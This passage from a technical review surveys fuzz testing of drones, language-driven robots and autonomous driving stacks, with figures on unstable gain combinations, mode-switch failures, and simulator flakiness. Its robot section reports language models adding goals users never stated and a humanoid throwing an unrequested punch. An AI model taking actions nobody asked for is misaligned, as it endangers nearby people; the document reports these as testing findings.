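ArduPilot's documented ranges for one such controller are 0.1 to 6 for P, 0.02 to 1 for I and 0 to 1 for D. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.5, and a user chooses P = 0.1, I = 0.8 and D = 0.4. Each value is within its range, but (0.5 + 0.1) × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.54, which is less than I, so the drone is unstable. It becomes stable if the user either raises P to 1, which makes the product 1.35, or lowers I to 0.5. No separate range for P can therefore be right, because it must either permit this unstable combination or exclude safe ones that also have P = 0.1.

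RVFuzzer tests some combinations of settings, but with 20 settings, trying three values for each of the other 19 gives more than a billion combinations for every setting under test. Han and colleagues' tool, LGDFuzzer, uses a neural network to avoid most of the test flights. They trained the network on logs of stable flights to predict a drone's next angles and turning speeds from its recent movements, sensor readings and settings. A genetic algorithm then varies 20 settings within their documented ranges and looks for combinations whose predicted state is far from the one in the log.

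Since the network learned only from stable flights, a large gap could mean that a combination is merely unfamiliar. Han and colleagues therefore flew all 2,319 suspicious combinations in a simulator with ArduPilot 4.0.3, and 2,036 of them (88%) caused trouble:

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Motors may not provide enough thrust | 968 |
| ArduPilot rejects the settings before take-off but accepts them in flight | 564 |
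| Drone leaves its planned path | 500 |
| Drone stops making progress | 2 |
| Drone crashes | 2 |

These 2,036 are combinations of values rather than separate bugs, and many probably share a cause. The 564 in the second row reveal an inconsistency in ArduPilot, which flags the settings as dangerous in its check before take-off but does not apply the same check to changes made during a flight.

LGDFuzzer also suggests safer ranges for the drone's settings, but narrowing them to exclude dangerous combinations leaves the operator less freedom. One set of ranges covered 28 of the combinations tested, only one of which was dangerous. A wider set covered 236, of which 133 were dangerous.

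### Tracing the boundary with stability theory

*RouthSearch* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) looks for the boundary between safe and dangerous combinations of gains instead of a range for each gain. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion gives a rough idea of the boundary's shape, but wind, sensor noise and the demands of each flight mode shift it, so RouthSearch has to simulate flights to find the actual boundary.

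The search fixes P and follows the boundary between safe flight and misbehavior across the possible values of I and D. At each value of D, it starts from the I where it found the boundary in the previous step. If the drone misbehaves, the search lowers I until the flight is safe. If the flight is safe, it raises I until the drone misbehaves. Following the boundary saves a lot of time, because ArduPilot's three ranges contain about six million combinations and one test can take several minutes.

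Wang and colleagues tested eight flight modes, four each in ArduPilot 4.4.1 and PX4 1.15. For comparison, they also tested combinations of settings spread across the whole space, using about 7,000 hours of computing time. On average, 92% of the combinations that RouthSearch marked as dangerous were dangerous, and it missed 15.3% of the dangerous ones. An autopilot could use the boundary to reject bad changes during a flight, but it would still accept about one dangerous combination in seven.

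In ArduPilot's return-to-launch mode, 99.7% of the warnings were correct, compared with 74% in its circle mode. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to their oracle, which counted some harmless deviations from a perfect circle as failures.

In 48 hours, RouthSearch found an average of 3,853 dangerous combinations per mode, compared with 449 for PGFuzz when limited to the same gains. These counts are a poor measure of the number of underlying faults, because a tool that has located the boundary can list many neighbouring combinations from the same fault. Wang and colleagues describe three bugs, two of which show how a bad setting in one part of an autopilot can stop another part from working properly.

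One bug involves the gains in the example above (P = 0.1, I = 0.8 and D = 0.4). In return-to-launch mode, the drone should fly home and land. With these gains, the simulated drone circled its home without getting any closer. It never landed because ArduPilot starts the landing in this mode only when the drone is within a set distance of the landing point. ArduPilot's developers acknowledged the bug.

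In the other case, ArduPilot's brake mode set the target speed to zero, but the unstable controller kept the drone moving. Brake mode ignores the pilot's control sticks, so the pilot could not use them to stop the drone.

The gains are a configuration fault, but the resulting failure is a module conflict of the mismatched form. The flight mode relies on the position controller eventually following commands and has no fallback if it doesn't. Rejecting the gains would prevent the failure, and a time limit after which the mode takes a different action might also prevent it.

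*ConTest* searches ArduPilot and PX4 for bugs, guided by Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that shrink as a stable system settles. It found 253 bugs, 58 of them new, and developers acknowledged 54.

*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repairs bad settings during flight by asking a language model for new values when the drone misbehaves. With the better of two models, it corrected 1,380 of 1,421 dangerous ArduPilot configurations, usually on the first attempt. The success rate alone doesn't show that the model works better than a simpler safeguard, such as restoring the default values.

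### Commands that arrive at the wrong moment

Drones can fail for reasons other than their settings. Many run mission software on top of the autopilot, and a human pilot with a remote control can take over from both. The mission software tracks its own state, such as "flying to waypoint", while the PX4 autopilot has a flight mode. The mission software steers in PX4's offboard mode, and the pilot steers in position-control mode.

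*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, January 2026) presented SaFUZZ, a fuzzer for the changes between these states and modes. The researchers used it to test Drone Response, search-and-rescue software that runs on PX4 and was developed by their own group at the University of Notre Dame.

Testing with SaFUZZ starts with a hazard analysis, in which an expert lists what could go dangerously wrong. The team then writes a test specification for each kind of hazard that sets out which states, commands, delays and disturbances the fuzzer may combine. SaFUZZ flies a simulated mission, waits until the drone reaches the chosen state, and sends a command after a random delay.

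| Hazard | What SaFUZZ varied | Flights | Failed flights | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mode change or pilot takeover goes wrong | Pilot's mode switches, throttle position | 3,600 | 10 | Takeover ignored during take-off; motors stay armed after landing in one PX4 mode |
| A failsafe action goes wrong | Commands to hover, land or return; wind, satellite and compass disturbances | 6,480 | 56 | Land command ignored while hovering; return command ignored during take-off; satellite noise makes the drone alternate between landing and take-off |
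| Functions interact badly | Pilot's mode switches after the drone crosses a geofence (a virtual boundary) | 1,080 | 11 | Return to offboard mode during landing causes rapid switching and jerky flight; pilot takeover delayed after one breach and ignored after another |

SaFUZZ uses a decision tree to judge whether a test passed, because the right outcome depends on the command. For example, a drone that completes its mission has failed if the pilot ordered it to stop halfway. SaFUZZ groups similar failures and runs more tests under conditions close to those in each group. It then uses the results to draw a fault tree, a diagram of the smallest combination of conditions that leads to the failure.

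The pilot's takeover during take-off shows why the extra tests are useful. SaFUZZ ran 20 flights for each range of delays:

| Delay before the pilot's command | Flights in which PX4 ignored it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

The flight mode caused what looks like a random timing fault. Drone Response begins a take-off in PX4's stabilised mode and then changes to offboard mode. The takeover always failed in stabilised mode and always worked in offboard mode, so the delay mattered only because it determined which mode the drone was in.

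SaFUZZ reported 11 types of failure. Chambers and colleagues, working with Drone Response's lead architect, judged seven to be real problems with states or modes and one to be a fault in PX4. The other three were false alarms, which arose because the decision tree defined hover as a separate mode, while PX4 treats the hover command as position control.

Most of the genuine failures are module conflicts, since they depend on how the mission software and the autopilot interact. The rapid switching during landing is a case of competing commands, because offboard mode directs the drone to the mission's last target while landing mode directs it to descend. The ignored return command is closer to a mismatched assumption, because nobody had specified what "return" should mean for a drone that is still taking off.

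SaFUZZ tested a copy of the software from January 2024. Over the next 18 months, the developers fixed only one of the seven state and mode failures, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. They found one other failure of this kind, in a feature added later. This is strong evidence that ordinary testing had missed these failures. It is weaker evidence of how well SaFUZZ would work elsewhere, because people who knew the software well chose the hazards, and no one compared it with another fuzzer.

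### Repeating the failures on real aircraft

Few researchers check whether a simulated failure also happens on a real robot. Chur and colleagues count only 13 papers on real-world testing, less than a third of the number on simulation. RouthSearch's results, for example, come only from simulators.

Chambers and colleagues tried six of their seven state and mode failures on a real six-rotor drone with the same versions of the software. They left out the one that needed satellite noise, which they could not control outdoors. Four of the six happened again:

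- The drone began to land on command but then flew to its next waypoint.
- It ignored the pilot's takeover during take-off.
- It ignored the return command during take-off.
- It switched rapidly between offboard and landing modes, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash.

The two failures that did not recur in the field both involved a geofence. There, the drone obeyed the pilot as it should, and Chambers and colleagues conclude that the simulator models geofences badly. They may be right, but timing could also explain the difference. SaFUZZ could send a command 50 milliseconds after the drone reached the chosen state. In the field, one team member watched a screen and told the pilot when to act, which must have taken much longer. The take-off failure disappeared when the command came late enough, so a late command might have prevented these two failures as well.

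Han and colleagues also flew some of LGDFuzzer's combinations of settings on real drones, and 106 of them caused crashes or departures from the planned path. This shows that failures the simulator predicts from settings, like those it predicts from modes, can also happen on real drones, but the count doesn't show what share of the predicted failures would.

The real flights also tested whether a pilot could rescue the drone, and in the rapid-switching case the pilot could. In one of Han and colleagues' flights, the drone flew off course and kept going after the pilot switched it to landing mode. The flight log recorded that the autopilot could not stabilise the drone and land. Landing mode depended on the same badly tuned controllers that had caused the problem.

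## Experiments on robots that act on language

Drone Response and PX4 could misinterpret each other's messages even though they exchanged only a small, fixed set of commands. Many newer robots take spoken or written requests, so some part of their software has to translate open-ended language into one of the few dozen movements the robot can make.

### From a request to a movement

*Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual software stack in commercial robots. When someone asks a robot to come closer, speech recognition turns the sound into text and passes it to a large language model, which often runs in the cloud. The model also receives a system prompt, standing instructions that list the robot's actions and safety rules. It returns a spoken reply and, if it infers that the user wants the robot to act, a command such as "walk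 forward one metre". A translation layer matches the command to a stored skill, and smaller models and controllers turn the skill into motor movements.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) does all this in one neural network, with no readable command between the instruction and the movement. The model converts the instruction and a camera image into tokens, the small units it works with, and predicts new tokens that represent an action (*VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A final layer turns these into seven numbers: three for the distance the gripper should move, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The robot makes the movement, takes another picture and repeats the cycle.

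### Fuzzing commercial robots

Huang and colleagues built a fuzzer called TARS for the two-model stack. They tested three humanoid robots (Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1) and a robot dog (Unitree Go2) in 44 settings, running 133,400 executions in total. The settings included seven personas for the K1, such as a tutor and a pet.

TARS sends text to the robot to find movements that nobody requested, using the set of actions triggered so far as feedback. One search starts from a known action and tries inputs that are loosely associated with it but don't ask for it. Another starts from ordinary language. In that search, the model that writes the inputs has no access to the movements they caused and receives only the kind of rewording to try next from the search software. This keeps the model from writing disguised commands.

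Companion robots often gesture without being asked, so a wave after a strange input proves little. Before each search, Huang and colleagues sent meaningless inputs to find the robot's default movements, which TARS then excluded from its scoring. This matters for robots such as the Go2, which moved in response to at least 99.7% of inputs, compared with at most 43.3% for the G1.

TARS then replays each promising input six times in new sessions: twice with no earlier conversation, twice after a neutral one and twice after a distracting one. These replays verified up to 94% of the G1's actions. Depending on which language model wrote the inputs, 78% to 100% passed the replays on the X2, 28% to 90% on the G1 and 4% to 50% on the Go2.

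### Which part misread the other

Huang and colleagues looked for where a misunderstanding began by comparing what the user wanted, how the language model interpreted the user's request, and what the lower layer did.

Sometimes the language model responds correctly to the user, but the translation layer misinterprets the response. The translation layer relies partly on matching patterns in text, so it can treat a movement mentioned in the response as a command, even when the robot isn't meant to make that movement. This caused the G1 to throw a punch after a harmless request. It is a module conflict of the mismatched form, because the language model gave a good answer and the translation layer followed its own rules.

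Other failures are module errors in the language model, which issues a wrong command that the lower layer carries out correctly. The G1's language model once interpreted a complaint about an explanation as a request to walk. More often, the model interpreted the words correctly but added a goal that the user had never mentioned.

| What went wrong | Robots' own language models | Robots with a substituted model | Total |
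|---|---|---|---|
| Lower layer misread the language model | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| Language model misread the user | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Language model added a goal | 664 | 576 | 1,240 |

About 94% of the 1,388 cases began in the language model, so module conflicts were a small minority. However, almost half of the cases came from robots that Huang and colleagues had modified. They connected Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 to the G1 and the Go2, using system prompts and action lists they had reconstructed. The manufacturers' own prompts might have prevented some of these cases.

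The system prompt seems to greatly affect the number of cases. With the same 19 actions available, the K1 produced no cases with one persona and 140 with another.

The rarer module conflicts may still be more dangerous. The Go2 is supposed to ask for confirmation before it leaps forward, but it asks only if the language model recognises a risky request. If the translation layer starts the leap by mistake, the robot leaps without asking. The check would be more reliable in the layer that starts the movement, because every command passes through it.

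### Searching for scenes in which a VLA fails

VLATest, a fuzzer by Wang and colleagues, creates simulated tabletop scenes from scratch. It chooses a target object, adds other objects as distractions, places them all at random, and can change the lighting and the camera position. It rejects impossible tasks, such as putting an apple inside a drink can.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested seven models, released between December 2022 and June 2024, on 18,604 scenes. The models picked up the right object in 12.8% of scenes on average, and the best model's success rate was 34.4%. The average success rate for putting one object inside another was 0.5%. Rewording the instruction reduced the pick-up success rate by about a third on average, but did not reduce it for OpenVLA, the newest of the seven, which contains a large language model.

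The researchers also took the 1,434 scenes that a model had passed and ran each one three more times under changed conditions. The models succeeded in 61.3% of runs with different lighting, but in only 34% of runs with the camera moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 5 degrees.

Some of these failures could be due to chance, because Wang and colleagues compared the results with the original passes, not with repeats of the unchanged scenes. But chance is a poor explanation for the drop in passes after the camera moved. OpenVLA had originally passed 127 scenes in which it had to move one object near another. It passed all of them again in every run with changed lighting, but only about a third after the camera moved.

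Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tested OpenVLA and three newer models. Their fuzzer learns from earlier runs which scenes are likely to fail. In one version, it scores each candidate scene as

score = α × p + (1 − α) × d,

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the distance from scenes already tried, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weight α rises during the search, up to 0.85. Suppose scene A has p = 0.8 and d = 0.2, while scene B has p = 0.5 and d = 0.6. Halfway through, α is 0.5, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.55, and the fuzzer runs the less familiar scene B. Later, with α at 0.8, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.52, so it runs A.

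The task was to pick up one of seven objects in simulation. Kanwal and colleagues repeated each 200-test search ten times.

| Model | Failures, random scenes | Failures, varied scenes | Failures, best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing varied scenes hardly helped, but predicting failures did, so the failures cluster in particular kinds of scene. The last column slightly overstates the method's performance because it shows the best of four versions for each model.

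Kanwal and colleagues describe GR00T's success rate as dropping from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate dropped because the guided search gave the same model harder scenes, so 34.7% doesn't estimate how often it would succeed in ordinary use. The random scenes are better for comparing models, and on those the newer models do much better than OpenVLA. OpenVLA's result agrees with VLATest's earlier finding that it failed to pick up the object in 94.1% of scenes.

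### Injecting faults into a simulated robot

VLATest and FATE-VLA count a test as passed if the robot completes the task, even if it does something dangerous on the way. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, check safety separately. EAST injects faults into a digital twin, a simulated copy of a robot and its surroundings. It has eight kinds of fault:

- hiding the target object in the camera image
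- deleting the target from the instruction
- swapping two objects or roles in the instruction
- moving an object
- changing its friction
- overriding a gripper command
- delaying one arm
- mistiming the release when one arm hands an object to the other

The simulated robot has two arms and performed six tasks, such as opening a microwave and putting a container on a plate. Two programs controlled it in turn: RDT, which takes a language instruction, and ACT, which uses only camera images and joint positions. For each test, EAST checks whether the fault took effect, whether the robot encountered the situation the fault was meant to create, and whether it then broke a safety rule.

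In the main experiment, 515 of 600 attempts produced valid tests. The robot broke a safety rule in 182 of these (35%), and in 82 of the 182 it completed the task anyway. An oracle that checked only the final result would have passed all 82. Choosing permitted faults at random caused violations about as often (36%), but EAST generated tests for all 74 possible combinations of task, program and fault, while random choice covered only 59 to 63.

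Some of the safety violations are less serious than the term suggests. In one test, the fault changed an instruction to put a container on a plate into one to put the plate on the container. The robot released the container too far from the plate, then put it on the plate. EAST recorded a safety violation for the misplaced release and a success for completing the original task, even though the robot had not followed the instruction it received.

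It is also unclear how many of the violations the faults caused. In a separate experiment with 200 runs per fault, violations occurred in 67 or 68 runs for each of five very different faults: deleting the target from the instruction, swapping objects, moving an object, changing friction and delaying an arm. Such similar numbers suggest that many of these violations might have happened without the faults.

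Tian and colleagues ran 1,600 controls in which the fault had no effect, and EAST reported no safety failures. But EAST counts a safety failure only if the robot encountered the situation that the fault was meant to create, so it seems that no control run could count as a failure, whatever the robot did. Dropping this condition and applying the safety rules to the control runs would show how many violations depended on the faults.

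### Deciding that a movement was unintended

RoboFuzz could check a robot's speed against a data sheet, but no data sheet specifies whether a companion robot should wave when someone says goodbye. TARS uses another language model to judge whether the input gave the robot a reason to move. Most of the 1,240 cases of added goals depend on this judgement, and some users might like a robot to make a fitting gesture unasked. The judgement is easier for a punch or a leap, because a robot should not risk hurting someone without a clear request.

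In one test on the G1, Huang and colleagues recorded 1,783 commands, but motion capture detected only 831 of the resulting actions. In 855 cases, the robot received a command it could not carry out in its current position, such as an order to walk while sitting. An oracle that checked only for movement would pass these cases, even though the same order to walk would have moved a standing robot. TARS therefore reads the robot's logs where they are available.

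In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) test a vision-language-action (VLA) model without having to define the correct movement. They run the model twice with related inputs and check whether the robot's two paths relate as they should. For example, the path should stay almost the same when an irrelevant object is added to the table, but it should change when the target moves.

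They applied five such rules to 9,320 pairs of runs with five models. A check of the final result found 4,295 failures. Adding a check that compared paths raised the total, by an amount that depended heavily on how large a difference they treated as important. The total was 7,822 failures with a threshold of 10 centimetres, 6,286 with 20 and 5,177 with 30.

Valle and colleagues chose these thresholds so that about 20%, 50% and 80% of the path differences in a preliminary analysis fell below them. About 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs broke a rule, close to the 80%, 50% and 20% expected from that choice, so these percentages reflect the thresholds more than the robots. Running the same input many times and measuring how much the path varies would give a better threshold.

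TARS's replays raise a similar question about chance. TARS counts an action as verified if at least one input reproduces it in at least one of the six replays. Suppose a robot makes a certain gesture in 10% of conversations, whatever the user writes. The chance that the gesture appears at least once in six replays is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%.

If the rule required three appearances out of six, the chance would be only 1.6%. Huang and colleagues use this stricter rule for sequences of several movements. The calibration reduces the problem for common gestures, but it uses only a few meaningless inputs, so it could miss a rarer gesture.

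Repeated runs are also necessary for measuring the effect of a change. Huang and colleagues took ten inputs that had reliably moved the G1 and reworded them without changing their meaning. The reworded inputs produced the same movement in 50% of runs, compared with 71.7% for the unchanged inputs. Without runs of the unchanged inputs for comparison, the effect of rewording would have seemed larger.

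Repeated runs were much more consistent in EAST, where Tian and colleagues replayed eight cases ten times each with new random numbers for the control program. All 80 replays matched the originals. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for those eight results, but it doesn't show that the injected fault caused them.

### When the modules merge

In the two-model stack, a tester can read the user's request, the language model's answer and the command to the robot, and see where the meaning changed. With a vision-language-action model (VLA), the tester sees only the inputs and the movement. If the robot picks up the wrong can, it may have misunderstood the request, confused two cans or aimed badly, and the movement could look the same in each case.

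Wang and colleagues divided the picking task into stages. On average, the models grasped the right object in 23.3% of scenes, lifted it in 15.7% and kept it lifted in 12.8%. These rates show when the attempts failed, but not why. The replay experiments on driving stacks corrected one module's output at a time, which is impossible if the modules have no separate outputs. Testers of end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a path, have the same problem.

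Merging modules prevents some conflicts. A VLA, for example, has no separate translation layer that could mistake a mention of a movement for a command. A failure inside a single model is by definition not a conflict between modules, but the model's movements may still not match its understanding.

Some VLAs make this disagreement visible by writing a short plan before they move. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) found that one such model's plans were always correct on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from movements that did not follow the plan. For example, the model may plan to pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead. Wu and colleagues had the model propose several movements, simulated the results, and used another AI model to choose the movement whose result best matched the plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%.

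A written plan also makes a replay experiment possible again. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a vision-language-action model (VLA) a corrupted instruction but replaced its written reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, so the text guided the robot's movements.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a study in which people assessed the written reasoning of a driving model, and better reasoning did not consistently go with better driving. A sensible explanation from a robot is therefore weak evidence of why it moved. A tester has to change the written reasoning and see whether the movement changes too.

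Other designs restore the boundary by pairing a VLA with a separate reasoning model. In *RoboThink* (2026), the reasoning model monitors the robot and corrects its movements when they drift from a good plan. Testers can inspect these corrections, but the new connection between the models can also fail. If the reasoning model wrongly estimates that the arm has drifted left, its correction will push an accurate movement off target.

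## Comparisons of fuzzers and repeated runs of their failures

Most of the fuzzers described so far outperformed other fuzzers in tests that their own developers designed. The developers chose the driving stack, roads, seeds and definition of a failure, and each choice can change which fuzzer performs best.

*Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) compared five fuzzers under the same conditions. The comparison did not include SimADFuzz, which Yang, Zhou and Chen had built.

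### Five fuzzers on equal terms

The comparison included AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz and three other fuzzers. TM-Fuzzer adds and removes vehicles near the ego vehicle during a drive. ScenarioFuzz uses a neural network to select risky scenarios before running them. SAMOTA replaces some simulations with quick estimates.

Each fuzzer tested Autoware and two end-to-end driving programs, InterFuser and LMDrive. LMDrive contains a large language model and takes driving instructions in ordinary language.

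The tests used two CARLA maps. Town01 has simple single-lane roads, and Town05 is larger, with multi-lane roads and crossroads. For each map, Yang and colleagues generated two sets of 100 seeds with the same random procedure. Each fuzzer ran for ten hours on each set. Autoware ran only on Town01 and without the red-light oracle, because it had compatibility problems with CARLA. The 50 searches took more than 500 hours in total.

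Two violations of the same type counted as one if they happened within 30 metres and 10 seconds of each other. The table gives the average number of distinct violations per search.

| Fuzzer | InterFuser | LMDrive | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM-Fuzzer | 85 | 54 | 33 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 73.3 | 62.8 | 36 |
| DriveFuzz | 63 | 55 | 23 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 48.5 | 49.3 | 20.5 |
| SAMOTA | 26.8 | 34.5 | 17.5 |

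AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA ranked fourth and fifth on all three stacks, but which fuzzer ranked first depended on the stack and the length of the test. On InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz was slightly ahead of TM-Fuzzer after five hours but well behind it after ten.

The choice of map mattered even more. TM-Fuzzer found an average of 54 violations in InterFuser on Town01 and 116 on Town05, probably because Town05's multi-lane roads let it create more overtaking and lane changes. DriveFuzz averaged 63 on both maps, so a researcher who tested only on Town01 would report that DriveFuzz is better, even though TM-Fuzzer found almost twice as many violations on Town05.

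Results also differed between seed sets for the same map. SAMOTA found 10 violations in LMDrive from one Town05 seed set and 50 from the other. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the seeds, but they ran each combination of fuzzer, stack and seed set only once. The fuzzers make random choices and CARLA does not repeat a drive exactly, so a second search from the same seeds might have given a very different number. Their advice to average over several maps and seed sets is sound whether the differences came from the seeds or from chance.

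### What the fuzzers count as a failure

Yang and colleagues had to write common oracles because the fuzzers' built-in oracles differ. By default, DriveFuzz reports a car as stuck after 20 seconds, ScenarioFuzz after 30 and TM-Fuzzer after 60. A car that stands still for 40 seconds on an empty road therefore fails with DriveFuzz and ScenarioFuzz but passes with TM-Fuzzer. DriveFuzz's paper gives the limit as 60 seconds, so the settings in the released program may not match the published description.

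DriveFuzz reports speeding once the car has been above the limit for three seconds, while TM-Fuzzer allows an extra 2 km/h. For red lights, both check whether the car almost stopped in the zone before the light, but AutoFuzz checks whether the rear of the car crossed the stop line on red. Only AutoFuzz's check catches a car that stops, waits a moment and then drives through the red light.

Even common oracles reported violations that were not the stack's fault. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 violations that TM-Fuzzer had found in InterFuser and blamed other road users for 13 of them. Collisions had the most false alarms, 12 out of 34.

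They then added some context to the oracles, which now ignore collisions at the rear of the ego vehicle, side collisions while it is stationary, lane departures of less than five seconds, and stops behind other stationary traffic. In a new ten-hour search, this cut reports from 36 to 16 and false alarms from 22 to two, without losing any of the 14 genuine violations.

Part of this improvement comes from a stricter definition of a genuine violation. In the sample of 100, all 44 lane departures counted as genuine, but in the new search 12 of the 14 counted as false alarms, apparently because they were brief and harmless.

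This distinction affects how fuzzers compare, because lane departures were the most common violation. They made up 176 of DriveFuzz's 252 violations in InterFuser and 148 of TM-Fuzzer's 340. TM-Fuzzer found about a third more violations than DriveFuzz in total, but about two and a half times as many when lane departures are excluded. Only 10 of DriveFuzz's 176 lane departures led to a collision, compared with 29 of ScenarioFuzz's 163.

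### Measuring how much a fuzzer has tried

Yang and colleagues also measured code coverage and map coverage, because a violation count doesn't show how widely a fuzzer has explored the possible driving situations. Map coverage is the share of points, spaced 5 metres apart along the roads, that the ego vehicle visits.

TM-Fuzzer had the highest map coverage with InterFuser (97% of Town01 and 47% of Town05) and found the most violations. Yang and colleagues conclude that map coverage is a useful addition to the violation count. But the two measures are only loosely related. With LMDrive on Town01, DriveFuzz covered 66% of the map and AV-Fuzzer 27%, yet they found 52.5 and 52 violations. Part of the relationship also comes from the counting method, which always counts two violations more than 30 metres apart separately.

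Code coverage was almost useless for comparing fuzzers. It ranged from 32.40% to 32.45% on InterFuser and from 40.07% to 40.12% on LMDrive, a difference of fewer than ten lines. DriveFuzz reached one line that AV-Fuzzer did not. That line handles compass readings that go missing because of a known bug in CARLA.

Code coverage on Autoware differed little between the five fuzzers, ranging from 13.35% to 14.30%, although it might be expected to work better on a stack of separate modules, which has more hand-written rules. Most of the difference was in programs that monitor the computer's processes and graphics card, and coverage of perception and control was identical for all five.

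However, none of the five uses code coverage as feedback. The experiment shows that code coverage is a poor way to rank these fuzzers, but a fuzzer designed to reach new code might still find failures. Only about 11% of Autoware's measured planning code ran in any of the searches. The rest may include code for features that the tests had switched off and rules that no scenario triggered.

### Why the same scenario can end differently

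A simulator runs many tasks at once, such as drawing camera images, calculating each vehicle's movement and controlling the background traffic. The order in which they finish can change from run to run. Order can affect even the result of an addition, because computers round decimal numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

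Some software also schedules tasks by the computer's clock instead of the simulated time. One computer may take ten real seconds to simulate one second of driving and another only two, so the same task starts at different points in the drive on the two computers.

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which was built for games and films, where speed matters more than exact repetition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) explains that game engines are seldom deterministic, and uses CARLA to show how this limits the precision of experiments. CARLA also doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). Two runs of a scenario could therefore contain different traffic without the tester noticing.

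A difference of a few centimetres in position can decide which vehicle goes first at a junction. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes a scenario in which the ego vehicle meets a red car at a four-way stop. In one run, the ego vehicle got through safely. In another it hit the red car, in a third the two cars blocked each other, and in a fourth the ego vehicle hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

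### How common flaky scenarios are

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.10.1 with the driving program TransFuser++, after ruling out randomness in the program itself. Results varied between runs in 40 of the scenarios (31.3%). In MetaDrive, a much simpler simulator, all 200 scenarios gave consistent results.

The figure of about a third includes every scenario in which the number of violations of any type changed between runs. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others therefore counted as flaky, although it failed every time. In the most variable scenario, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in all ten runs, and only CARLA's count of the collisions varied, from zero to five. The share of scenarios that sometimes passed and sometimes failed must therefore be lower than 31.3%, unless every other flaky scenario did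 both.

The same team repeated the study with a newer version of CARLA (0.9.15) and 220 short scenarios. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin report in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) that 96 of the scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, compared with three of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The scenarios differed from the earlier ones, so the increase doesn't show that CARLA has become less reliable. Collisions with other vehicles, which most fuzzers are designed to find, were among the results that varied most.

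This time they also compared the recorded sensor data and driving commands step by step. All 220 CARLA scenarios differed between runs, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor data. This suggests that most of the variation begins when CARLA sets up the scenario, and that a better set-up procedure could make many drives repeatable.

They report that the similarity of two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. This sounds worse than it is, because their measure multiplies the similarities of all the steps up to that point. Twelve seconds contain 240 steps, each with one set of sensor data and one command. If each of these 480 items were 99.5% similar, the product would be 0.995⁴⁸⁰, or about 9%.

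*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied several other setups. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that flakiness affected between 4% and 74% of tests, depending on its type and the setup. Rerunning the tests also changed the scores that guide a search and the number of failures it found. A flaky simulator can therefore affect the search itself as well as its final results, since a fuzzer may drop a promising seed because a test happened to pass.

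### How many reruns are enough

Suppose a scenario fails in 30% of runs, and a developer hopes that a change to the planner has reduced this to 5%. The tester reruns the scenario, and if the number of failures reaches a set limit, decides that the rate is still 30%.

| Runs | Failures needed to decide on 30% | Chance of error if the rate is 30% | Chance of error if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
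| 1 | 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 15% | 9% |
| 20 | 3 | 4% | 8% |
| 24 | 4 | 4% | 3% |

The tester needs 24 runs to keep both chances of error below 5%. Distinguishing 30% from 20% with the same confidence would take about 200 runs.

Running a scenario 24 times takes two hours if each run takes five minutes. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each, so 24 runs would take more than five hours. A fuzzer can report 300 collisions in one search, and rerunning each one 24 times at five minutes a run would take 25 days on one simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a shorter check before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios run ten times each. At five minutes a run, this takes about 25 hours for 30 scenarios and shows roughly how flaky the setup is, but ten runs are too few to measure any one scenario's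 failure rate accurately.

Replay experiments that trace a crash to a module must also account for variation between runs. If a scenario ends in a crash in 30% of runs, a tester who corrects the perception module's output and reruns the scenario once has a 70% chance of seeing no crash, even if the correction had no effect. FusED avoids this problem by removing the variable delays between openpilot and CARLA.

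### Simulators that have to agree

A failure that repeats on every run can still come from the simulator. One precaution is to run the scenario in a second simulator and see whether the stack fails there too.

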